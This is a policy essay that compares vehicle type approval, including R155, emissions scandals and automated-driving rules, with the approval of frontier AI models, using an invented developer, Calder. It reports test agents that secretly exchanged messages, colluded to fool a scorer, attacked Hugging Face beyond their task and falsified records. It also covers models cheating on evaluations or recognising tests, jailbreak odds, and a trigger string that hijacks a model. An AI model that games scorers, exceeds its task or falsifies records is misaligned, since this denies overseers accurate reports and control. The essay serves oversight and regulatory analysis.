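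Tests before release can also miss rare situations. If one conversation in 100,000 contains something that makes Heron misbehave, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including one. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 1,000 such conversations daily.

Attackers don't choose their prompts at random either. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's tests GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals), up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, someone who makes 26 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone who finds a method that works can also publish it. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described an automated technique that produces general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

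### Tests of hacking skill in 2026

Hacking is one of the easier abilities to test, because a model either takes over a simulated network or doesn't. AISI's results show that such tests are useful but quickly go out of date. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a single skill. A year later, one model succeeded 73% of the time.

One of AISI's simulations, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, averaging 22 steps over ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and notes that the network had no active defences. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos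 Preview then did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

| Model | Simulation | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

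Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the newer version of Mythos Preview may not be better on this simulation. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of about one in four.

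The result also depends on how much computation the testers allow. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes a model's measured ability, and even how fast the field seems to advance. A certificate that a model cannot take over a network would therefore have to state the limit used in the test, and an attacker who paid for more computation could still use the model to take one over.

Forecasts of the next model's abilities have been poor too. AISI measures how long a hacking task, in human working time, models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies nearly a threefold increase in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Newer models have since exceeded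 both. Salvador proposes that developers get approval before training, and they would need good forecasts of this kind to do so.

Different evaluators can also reach different conclusions about one model. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra took full control of a hardened operating system by combining several of its flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the Elite ones. Someone who read only Irregular's results might have thought that well-defended targets were still safe from the model.

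OpenAI handled this uncertainty sensibly. Its top risk level for hacking, called Critical, covers a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help. Before release, OpenAI wrote that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" this level, and it required extra safeguards. An approval authority could make this a general rule by requiring developers to protect a model as if it had a dangerous ability unless they can show that it doesn't.

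### The agents that left their test

Dangerous tendencies are harder to test for than abilities, because a model may show them only in circumstances the testers did not deliberately create.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill in which each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

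Nobody had told the agents to do this. Some of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given those tasks often looked for ways to cheat. The agents worked together to try to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

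Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed what they would do as a group. If an authority had tested 1,200 agents separately and seen no failure, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 0.25%. But once agents share information, their runs are no longer independent trials, and one agent's discovery can change what all the others do. An authority should therefore test as many agents together as customers will use together.

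OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, in the same week that the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for general release. The incident suggests that a short review before release is unlikely to find this kind of behavior. It doesn't show how the released model would have behaved by itself, because an unreleased internal model also took part in the experiments. There had been some warning, because OpenAI's agents had already caused incidents during training, which METR did not examine.

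The investigation also shows that it is hard to establish what happened even afterwards. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some entries, though only on a small scale. Unlike a car on a test track, an AI agent may be able to alter the tester's notes, so an authority that tests agents has to keep its records out of their reach.

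AISI also had an incident, in which agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install).

By then AISI had a simulation that tests for such attacks, and in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made them more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI had found Astra much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to bypass safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve in one setting and get worse in another. An authority that relied on either test alone would have misjudged the model.

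### Volkswagen and tests that a product can recognise

This section has so far assumed that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The same assumption about vehicles has already failed badly in type approval.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. European authorities had approved these cars, and the EPA, which certifies emissions before sale, had also missed the problem.

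The official tests followed a published laboratory routine, which made them easy to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

European law had banned such software since 2007, so the EU strengthened testing and enforcement. Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass an emissions test on public roads, where traffic, weather and driving style vary. Carmakers must tell the authority about any strategy that changes how the emission controls work. The 2018 approval law also lets the European Commission test cars itself, order recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

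Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, and investigators could find it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training material contains many descriptions of tests. There would then be no piece of code to find, and the developer may not know that the model behaves differently in tests. A ban modelled on the EU's ban on such software would cover a developer that deliberately trained a model to behave well only in tests, but not a tendency that arose by accident.

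Models can work out where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform and taken steps to hide the surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. The experiment did not test whether the agent behaved differently as a result.

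Testing models under realistic conditions, as road tests do for cars, would be a partial remedy. Calder could mix test questions into copies of real customer requests, and the authority could open ordinary accounts without telling Calder. These methods would work for chat, but no authority can let an agent attack a real hospital's network to test it. Testing for the most dangerous abilities and tendencies therefore requires simulations, which are the tests a model is most likely to recognise.

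Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Before GPT-5's release, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and turned up many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

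This is better evidence than test scores alone, but it requires unaltered records and written reasoning that reflects how the model reaches its answers. METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved. By July 2026 AISI was finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so testers have to read what the model did before they trust its score.

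### How vehicle regulators approve a car that has learned to drive

A self-driving car raises a milder form of the same problem, because much of its behavior comes from training. Testing alone can't settle whether it is safe enough. American driving causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, and the count might have to restart after a major software update.

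UNECE's vehicle forum therefore based its June 2026 rules for these cars, UN Regulation No. 185, on several kinds of evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the work said the draft relied more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

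The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system, much as R155 requires a certified CSMS. In its safety case, the manufacturer must explain how evidence supports each claim about the car. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads because, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, no single method is sufficient. Inside Global Tech explains that the authority audits whether the manufacturer's chosen scenarios cover everything reasonably foreseeable. The car must record relevant data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the car's performance and report serious events.

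Regulators pay particular attention to simulations because a maker could otherwise use a flattering one to support almost any claim. UN News reports that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A June amendment to the parallel global rules, which the United States and China can use, requires makers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An AI authority should ask for the same information about a simulated company network.

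The EU had already taken this approach in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles. According to the recitals, these systems are too complex to assess through tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

These rules are too new for anyone to know whether they work. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomes them as a beginning but says they do not definitively validate the technology. Authorities are also still deciding how to apply them. UNECE's experts may not adopt the guidance document until March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that in the summer the group responsible for testing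 gave up on adding guidance about how to identify critical situations, because no option won consensus.

In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of a road user should include animals. Others asked whether a car would then have to react to insects, and the group put off the decision. Driving is a far narrower activity than answering whatever a user types, yet regulators still find it hard to list everything a good driver takes into account.

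The forum has a separate group on artificial intelligence, which Britain and Germany proposed in March 2025. Its draft from May 2026 sorts the risks of learned systems into six categories, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

- the system as a whole, including poor documentation and governance
- the specification, such as a badly defined intended use
- the model and its training, including behavior that nobody can explain
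- data, which someone may have tampered with or which may differ from real conditions
- verification, including tests that cover too little
- operation, where conditions change or the system fails to detect its own failures

This list would suit a frontier model much better than Annex 5 of R155, because most of its entries don't require an attacker. But the draft is a non-binding reference document with examples of good practice. An April version included a note that existing vehicle rules may need a review to cover the testing and updating of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The experts on automated driving will meet in The Hague from 7 December. Their agenda includes end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

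### Whether a safety case can do the same for a frontier model

Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety frameworks, and AISI has published templates for them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method.

British regulators introduced safety cases for nuclear plants in 1965. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a plant and update it until the plant closes. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier models mostly begin after development, and that developers use them to argue that a model is safe to release because testing found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers made throughout its design. They do test it, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they would not rely solely on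 a lack of crashes during testing to show that it is safe.

They also found a published example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. This omission is important because a developer would need that argument to explain why 3,000 clean tests in a simulation are evidence about 100 million real uses.

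Developers may not be able to make such a claim for long. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Less than a year and a half later, Claude Mythos Preview carried out a full takeover of AISI's simulated company network. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from using the ability, and that the model won't use it unprompted. Both claims are harder to support with tests than a claim that the model can't hack.

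Feakins and colleagues want evidence from earlier in the process, such as changes to training that keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. In October 2026, AISI tested one such change, removing dangerous material from the training data of protein models. This worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could undo it. Such evidence would strengthen a safety case for a hosted model, whose developer controls any further training, but would be much weaker for a model with published weights.

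Some researchers doubt that safety cases help. Ryan Greenblatt, who was one of METR's three investigators, has argued that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that must argue for a conclusion does have a reason to overlook evidence against it. Feakins and colleagues accept that a bad safety case is a bureaucratic exercise, which engineers call "paper safety", but reply that making a good one involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants. An authority could reduce the risk that contrary evidence is overlooked by paying an outside team to challenge the company's argument before deciding whether to approve the model.

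Suppose Calder writes a safety case arguing that the Heron agent will not seriously damage a customer's network. If the main evidence is that Heron behaved well in tests, every weakness described above applies. Calder could instead show that the agent has no permission to delete files, that separate software enforces this, and that a person must approve anything unusual. Engineers can check these limits much as they check the defences in a car, and the limits work even if Heron behaves differently when it detects a test. They can also fail, as OpenAI found when agents it had meant to isolate began exchanging messages, so testers need to try to break them.

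The limits also make the agent less useful. A self-driving car's safety case covers one activity under stated conditions, and the car can be compared with a human driver. A safety case for the Heron agent with ten approved tools could be almost as specific. One for Heron in general would have to cover any use its customers might think of, and nobody knows how to write that convincingly. An authority that began approving models now could accept narrow safety cases and refuse any application whose central claim was only that the tests had found nothing.

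## Monitoring, correction and withdrawal after release

Some faults will get past any test, so an approval is worth more if the maker can detect and correct problems after release. How much the maker can do depends on whether the product is a car, a hosted model or a set of published weights.

### One flaw in three products

Suppose Calder, the invented developer of Heron, has also published the weights of a smaller version, Heron Mini. A carmaker has installed Heron Mini in a million cars as a voice assistant that reads out text messages and can unlock the doors. A researcher then finds a string of meaningless characters that makes both models follow any instruction placed after it. Researchers have found such strings for real models.

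#### The car

A thief can text the string to a car's owner, followed by an instruction to unlock the doors. The cars log door commands and send the logs to the carmaker when they next go online. After about a week, the carmaker's analysts notice doors unlocking seconds after a message arrives.

The carmaker decides to remove the assistant's control of the locks. It checks the update as R156 requires, notifies the approval authority and releases the update. A month later, 850,000 cars have it. The others have no working data connection, or their owners keep postponing the installation, so the carmaker asks the owners of all these cars to visit a workshop. After a year, perhaps 30,000 cars still have the flaw, but the carmaker knows which ones.

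In practice, carmakers may see less than this. According to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), safety assessment of driver assistance and automated driving systems in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic vehicle inspections do not suit such systems, and an EU-funded project is still designing a way to monitor them.

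#### The hosted model

The flaw is more dangerous in the Heron agent, which can run commands on customers' networks. Calder searches its logs, finds 40 accounts that have used the string, suspends them and blocks the string the same day. Attackers soon find variants, so Calder stops the agent from running commands for two days while it retrains Heron. It then replaces every version it hosts, so nobody can keep using the old one.

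Calder does not store conversations under some business contracts, which leaves one gap in its monitoring. It can protect those customers but cannot tell them whether anyone attacked them last month.

#### The published weights

Calder posts a warning and corrected weights for Heron Mini, and the websites that distribute the old version agree to remove it. The websites had counted 200,000 downloads, but that does not show how many copies are in use, since one company may have put its copy on a thousand computers and another may have deleted it. Calder sees none of the traffic to these copies. The carmaker's staff read the warning and replace its copy, but a fraudster who finds the flaw useful keeps the old one.

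Publishing the weights also has an advantage here, because users can study the flaw and build their own defence without waiting for Calder. But this only helps users who want to fix the model.

### Recall and withdrawal in practice

The 2015 Jeep recall combined a quick fix with a slow one. Fiat Chrysler had the mobile network block the route the two researchers had used, which protected every affected car at once without owners having to do anything. It also mailed owners USB sticks with new software, which they could install themselves or have a dealer install.

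German officials can ban a car from the road if its owner ignores a recall for a compulsory repair, and they did this to some of Volkswagen's diesel cars. This was possible because every car has a registration number and a known keeper, but no such register exists for copies of an AI model.

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy, but customers may object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. Those users had lost a familiar assistant, but a hospital that had built its appointments system on the model would have had a much stronger complaint. An authority should therefore require developers to plan for sudden withdrawals.

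Once a model's weights are published, withdrawing approval would probably lead hospitals and banks to stop using it, but would not stop criminals. The authority therefore has to be stricter before publication. It should test the model without its safeguards and after further training aimed at removing its refusals. It could also require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months first, while the developer can still fix flaws that users find. This would delay useful research, and some flaws would appear only later, but the developer cannot reverse publication.

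### Cryptography that was weaker than anyone knew

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that some of the cryptography in use online is weaker than experts had believed. Each company had discovered this independently during tests of models it had not released. The flaws are mathematical, so they are as old as the algorithms themselves. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

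The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed US guidance to speed up the same change.

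No product changed that week, but any risk assessment that treated all standard cryptography as unbreakable was now out of date. For example, the maker of the invented braking controller in the discussion of ISO/SAE 21434 had switched to digital signatures after someone published a tool for stealing the controller's shared key. It would have rated forging a signature as practically impossible.

Nobody outside a small group knows whether the weaknesses affect signatures of that type. If they did, and someone published a program that exploited them, an expert might forge an update in a week with an ordinary computer, without needing to buy a used controller. On the standard's sample scale, the time would score 1, the expertise 6 and the other three factors 0. The total of 7 means high feasibility, so the risk value would return to 5.

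The carmaker cannot calculate a reliable score today, because it does not know which algorithms are weak. It can list every place where its cars and servers use the older methods and plan as if an attack will become public. It should also move early, because it can use the old signature method to deliver the new one only while the old one is still trustworthy. After that, the cars would have to go to workshops. Some cars may be impossible to convert, because the new signatures are larger and an old controller may have little memory to spare. A common older signature takes up 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of the main post-quantum standard takes up 2,420.

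An AI developer would have to reopen its assessment too. Calder relies on encryption when it moves Heron's weights between data centres, and a thief who recorded an encrypted transfer last year might be able to read it later. Calder would also have to ask whether Heron could help someone find such weaknesses, a capability its pre-release tests may not have covered. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models for this reason. They can do so because they host those models, but Calder could not add a safeguard to copies of Heron Mini already downloaded.

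### When support ends

R155's duties last until no car of the type is in use, but its drafters never agreed on how long a manufacturer should support its cars. In June 2019 a co-chair of the drafting group reported this to the working party and said that national rules would apply. The session reports collected under UNECE's *Proposal for draft guidelines on cyber security and data protection* (2017) also record Spain's concern that the draft guaranteed nothing over a car's whole life.

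In March 2020, the carmakers' association OICA questioned whether such duties belonged in the 1958 Agreement. It argued that this treaty sets the conditions for putting vehicles on the market, while a separate 1997 treaty deals with whether they stay in good condition (UNECE, *1958 Agreement and lifetime/lifecycle considerations*, 2020). UNECE's secretariat had already answered part of this objection, saying that it knew of nothing that limited the 1958 Agreement to new vehicles and that some existing regulations covered the durability of emission controls.

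Germany reopened the matter in May 2026 in a paper published as UNECE's *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*. It asked about the legal basis of these duties, the authority they concern, and manufacturers that close. In September the working party discussed other changes to R155, according to UNECE's *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), but the record of that discussion contains no answer to these questions.

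Manufacturers can go out of business while their cars are still on the road. After the American electric carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, car owners formed an association to try to keep their cars' software and parts available. The approval documents may not outlast the cars either. The text of R155 on EUR-Lex requires the authority to ensure that they remain available for at least ten years after production ends, and many cars last longer.

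In *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)*, the VDA, Germany's carmakers' association, gives practical reasons for setting an end date for cybersecurity support. A manufacturer has to choose a car's hardware before anyone knows what attacks it will face, and defences against attackers who use AI or quantum computers may be impossible to add once production has ended. Suppliers of standard software support it only for a limited time. Maintaining old development tools also takes up the time of scarce engineers.

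The VDA would let manufacturers set different support periods for parts that affect driving, parts with online connections, and optional online services. Once support ends, manufacturers would only have to monitor passively, under their general duty to watch their products. Separate periods for brakes and apps make sense, and the cryptography announcement supports the VDA's point about hardware. But manufacturers that set their own end dates have a reason to choose early ones, which would hurt people who buy used cars. Regulators should at least set a minimum period and require manufacturers to publish the end date by the time they sell the car.

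A hosted model has a much clearer end, because Calder can switch Heron off. But the weights will still be in storage and a thief could run them, so Calder's duty to protect them should last until it deletes them. If Calder went bankrupt, the service would stop, but the weights might be its most valuable asset. An AI law should require any buyer of the weights to obtain its own certificate before running the model.

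R155's end point would not work for Heron Mini, because nobody could establish that the last copy was gone. Calder could reasonably owe its users warnings and corrected versions for a fixed number of years. After that, people could keep using the unsupported model indefinitely, as they can an old car, but without a yearly inspection.

### How quickly makers must report

R155's yearly report looks slow compared with newer rules. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required the manufacturers it covers to report attacks through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines, which the table compares with those for cars and AI incidents.

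| Rules | What must be reported | First report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| R155 | Results of monitoring | At least yearly | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are using | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | 14 days after a fix is available |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A severe security incident | 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | Within a month |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 60 days after the incident is resolved |
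| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours | None |

The rules with shorter reporting deadlines cover fewer problems. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has to report a flaw only once it has reliable evidence that a malicious person is exploiting it, so a researcher's discovery is not enough. Medam found no such evidence for any of the 75 vehicle-related products in the November 2026 study of EU cybersecurity law. The string that defeats Heron would probably not count as an AI incident either until it caused harm or a security breach. R155 would require a carmaker to report a relevant new kind of attack, but only in its yearly report, perhaps eleven months later. An AI law should require quick reports of serious incidents and frequent lists of known flaws that the developer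 has not yet fixed.

A short deadline also helps little if the maker does not know what is happening, because the time is counted only from when it finds out. Calder might learn of an attack on the hosted Heron within minutes, but it might never learn of one that used Heron Mini, or might learn of it from a newspaper.

### Reports that never reach the carmaker

Even a prompt report can go to the wrong place. Medam took 75 products from hacking contests and public records of vulnerabilities. They included chargers, phone apps, trackers and dashcams as well as cars. The Cyber Resilience Act appeared to cover 47 of them. Twenty-eight of those could affect a vehicle even though no carmaker's risk assessment included their makers.

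The Bosch Drivelog Connector, which plugged into a car's diagnostic port and sent data to a phone, shows how this happens. In February 2017 a security company told Bosch about two flaws, one of which could let an attacker stop the engine. Bosch published a security notice less than two months later, but there is no public record that it told the carmakers whose cars were affected. As with the MiCODUS tracker, a carmaker with no record of the device would probably have missed the notice.

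In November 2024 a group of hackers warned Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, that location data for about 800,000 vehicles was exposed, and the flaw was fixed within about a month. One corporate group controlled the service, the cars and the repair, so the warning did not have to pass between companies.

The EU's new reporting rules do not require device makers to tell carmakers about a flaw. A device maker must report it to a national response team and ENISA, and must also inform affected users. ENISA adds the flaw to the EU's public database only once a fix exists and the maker agrees. A carmaker that finds a flaw in another company's device may also have trouble reporting it, because makers must provide a contact address only for units sold from December 2027 or substantially modified after that. Medam cites an earlier study of 77 plug-in devices on the American market, in which researchers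 could find no contact for the makers of 30 of them.

The law may cover even fewer devices than the main count suggests. An older UN regulation on electromagnetic interference lets makers have car accessories approved as vehicle components. If being eligible for this approval is enough to make an accessory a component, 22 of the 47 products would fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act without coming under R155. Medam classified the products alone and chose them from lists with many chargers, so the counts do not show how common the problem is in the market. The legal texts contain no duty to tell the carmaker, so that finding does not depend on the counts.

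The study's two suggestions would be cheap to carry out. Device makers could publish their notices to users in a machine-readable form, naming the part of the vehicle the device connects to. Carmakers could keep a record for each kind of device that owners fit, so that a warning about any tracker would reach somebody who understands the brakes or the fuel supply.

### Firms that build on models

R155 has a similar gap between a manufacturer and its business customers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in April 2026 that companies operating fleets of self-driving cars are customers, not suppliers. R155's supplier rules therefore do not cover them, and the regulation does not define how to manage the risks they create. For example, an attacker who broke into an operator's computers might be able to send commands to its cars. The UK suggested that manufacturers identify these risks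 and tell operators the minimum security they need.

Calder's business customers are in the same position as those operators. Suppose a company builds an appointments assistant for hospitals on the hosted Heron, and the assistant sends a patient's records to a stranger after reading an odd message. The company assumes its own software is at fault and adds a filter. If it never tells Calder, the flaw remains in every other product built on Heron.

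Information also has to pass from the developer to those who use its model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to firms that build on those models. Calder knows which customers pay for the hosted Heron, so it could warn them all about a flaw within an hour. It may not know which hospitals bought the assistant, and would depend on the company that sold it to pass on the warning. A condition of approval could be that Calder's contracts require reporting in both directions.

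Contracts would not help with Heron Mini if people can download it without signing one. A small firm might fine-tune it on medical texts and publish the result as ClinicHelper, which another firm might then build into a hospital product. If Calder later warned of a flaw in Heron Mini, the hospital would search its software list for that name and find nothing. Comparing hashes would not reveal the link either, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The Cyber Resilience Act has the same weakness with ordinary software, since it requires manufacturers to list only top-level components and does not require them to share the list. The remedy for models is a record that names the original model and version and stays with every product built on it, even after several firms have modified the model.

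## Whether R155 works and whether authorities can judge

Copying R155 for AI makes sense only if R155 has made cars more secure and if authorities can tell a secure car from an insecure one. Carmakers have clearly changed their practices because of the regulation, but it is much less certain that their cars have become harder to hack.

### Withdrawn models and higher costs

In early 2024 Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in Europe because of R155. Press reports named nine affected models. In July 2024 S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, confirmed five of them: the Porsche Macan, Boxster and 718 Cayman, and the Audi R8 and TT. Porsche and Audi could still sell these cars in countries that do not apply R155.

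The firm estimated that adapting an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. Spread over 300,000 cars, $1 million is about $3 each, but over the last 1,000 cars of an old model it is $1,000 each. It therefore made sense to drop models that sold in small numbers or were near the end of production.

The withdrawals show that carmakers took the deadline seriously, but the five models were not necessarily easy to hack. A company might also drop a fairly secure car if proving its security cost too much. The withdrawals also did not protect people who already owned one of the cars.

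R155 also changed how carmakers work. They have to assess risks regularly, test their cars by attacking them, and pay for security specialists and monitoring centres. According to S&P Global Mobility, many are redesigning their cars around a few central computers with built-in encryption, which makes compliance cheaper. But carmakers also wanted central computers for other software, so R155 is not the only reason for the redesign.

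### Hacked cars and their approvals

Nobody appears to have published a controlled before-and-after study of R155's effect on security. In *Connected and Exposed*, Hegyi and Erdődi (2025) analysed 16 standards and regulations, including R155, and noted that researchers rarely compare real attacks with the defences these rules require. Their analysis compares what the rules cover, so it cannot show whether cars that meet them are harder to attack.

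Hacking contests give some evidence about the security of actual products. Pwn2Own Automotive, a yearly contest in Tokyo, pays researchers for previously unreported flaws. They found 49 in 2024, 49 in 2025 and 76 in 2026. Most were in chargers and aftermarket entertainment systems, which do not need R155 approval. In 2024 one team broke into a Tesla's modem and entertainment system. In 2025 a Tesla unit was again available, but nobody signed up to attack it, so the lack of a successful attack that year is no evidence about its security.

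The table shows what is known about the R155 status of that Tesla and of the products in some other well-known cases.

| Case | Year made public | Approved under R155? |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep Cherokee, brakes and engine controlled remotely | 2015 | No, R155 did not exist |
| Tesla modem and entertainment system at Pwn2Own | 2024 | Unknown; the contest was before the July 2024 deadline |
| Kia website flaw that let strangers unlock cars | 2024 | No, the researchers worked on American cars |
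| Location data for about 800,000 Volkswagen group cars | 2024 | Probably a mixture |
| 2020 Nissan Leaf, steering controlled remotely | 2025 | No, the car was built before R155 applied |
| Bluetooth flaws in Volkswagen, Skoda and Mercedes units | 2025 | Unknown for the tested units |

None of these cases clearly involves a car developed under a certified management system from the start. That might mean such cars are more secure, but they are also still rare, and researchers often buy older cars and parts because they are cheap.

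Counting incidents cannot show whether R155 works either. Suppose R155 halves the number of successful attacks per connected car. If the number of connected cars doubles meanwhile, and better monitoring triples the share of attacks that carmakers notice, the number of reported attacks triples (0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3). R155 would look like a failure although each car had become safer. Poor monitoring could also make R155 look effective when it isn't, because carmakers that miss attacks don't report them. Most cars on EU roads also predate the regulation, since their average age is about 12 years.

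Researchers could fairly test whether R155 works. It applied to new vehicle types two years before it applied to all new cars, so for a while the same companies sold both cars approved under R155 and cars that were not. Researchers could buy some of each, matched by age and price, and give testers a fixed number of hours to break into each car without telling them how it had been approved. Newer designs also have newer chips, so this comparison would not completely isolate the effect of R155, but it would be far better evidence than anything available now.

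### How authorities check one another

An authority that applies R155 must have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment (paragraph 5.3.1), but the regulation does not specify how many. Its main protection against a weak authority is a procedure in which authorities show each other how they make their assessments.

An authority must upload its methods and criteria to DETA, a secure UN database, at least 14 days before it grants its first R155 approval. UNECE requires enough detail for other authorities to understand the minimum performance the authority accepts for each requirement and how it checks that a manufacturer meets that minimum (5.3.3). The other authorities then have 14 days to comment (5.3.4).

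If the authority cannot take a comment into account, both sides must seek clarification under the procedures of the 1958 Agreement. The responsible UNECE working party then agrees on a common interpretation, which every authority must follow (5.3.5). The authority must upload each approval with its supporting documents within 14 days of granting it (5.3.6). Other countries may study these documents and start a dispute if they disagree (5.3.7).

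An authority that uploads its methods on 1 March can grant its first approval on 15 March, the last day for comments, so a serious objection may arrive too late to affect that approval. Other authorities also don't have to read the methods. Still, this is more disclosure than exists for AI, since the US government has kept its standards for reviewing frontier models secret.

### Whose certificate counts

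Countries that apply R155 must accept each other's vehicle approvals, but they disagree about whether to do the same for management system certificates. In September 2025, several delegations to the working party opposed automatic mutual recognition of these certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Industry representatives replied that carmakers might need it in some situations.

The report of that session gives no reasons for the opposition, but the proposal that five European governments made in May 2026 does. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) explains that they wanted the same authority to issue the certificate and the vehicle approval, so that it could assess the company and the car as a whole and it would be clear who reports to whom. According to the same source, the UK added in August that the change would ensure compliance with the 1958 Agreement.

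Suppose Germany has certified a carmaker's processes and the Netherlands approves its cars. A Dutch tester then finds that the engineers knew about a flaw and didn't fix it. The company's processes may be at fault, but only Germany can withdraw the certificate, and German officials may never have seen the car.

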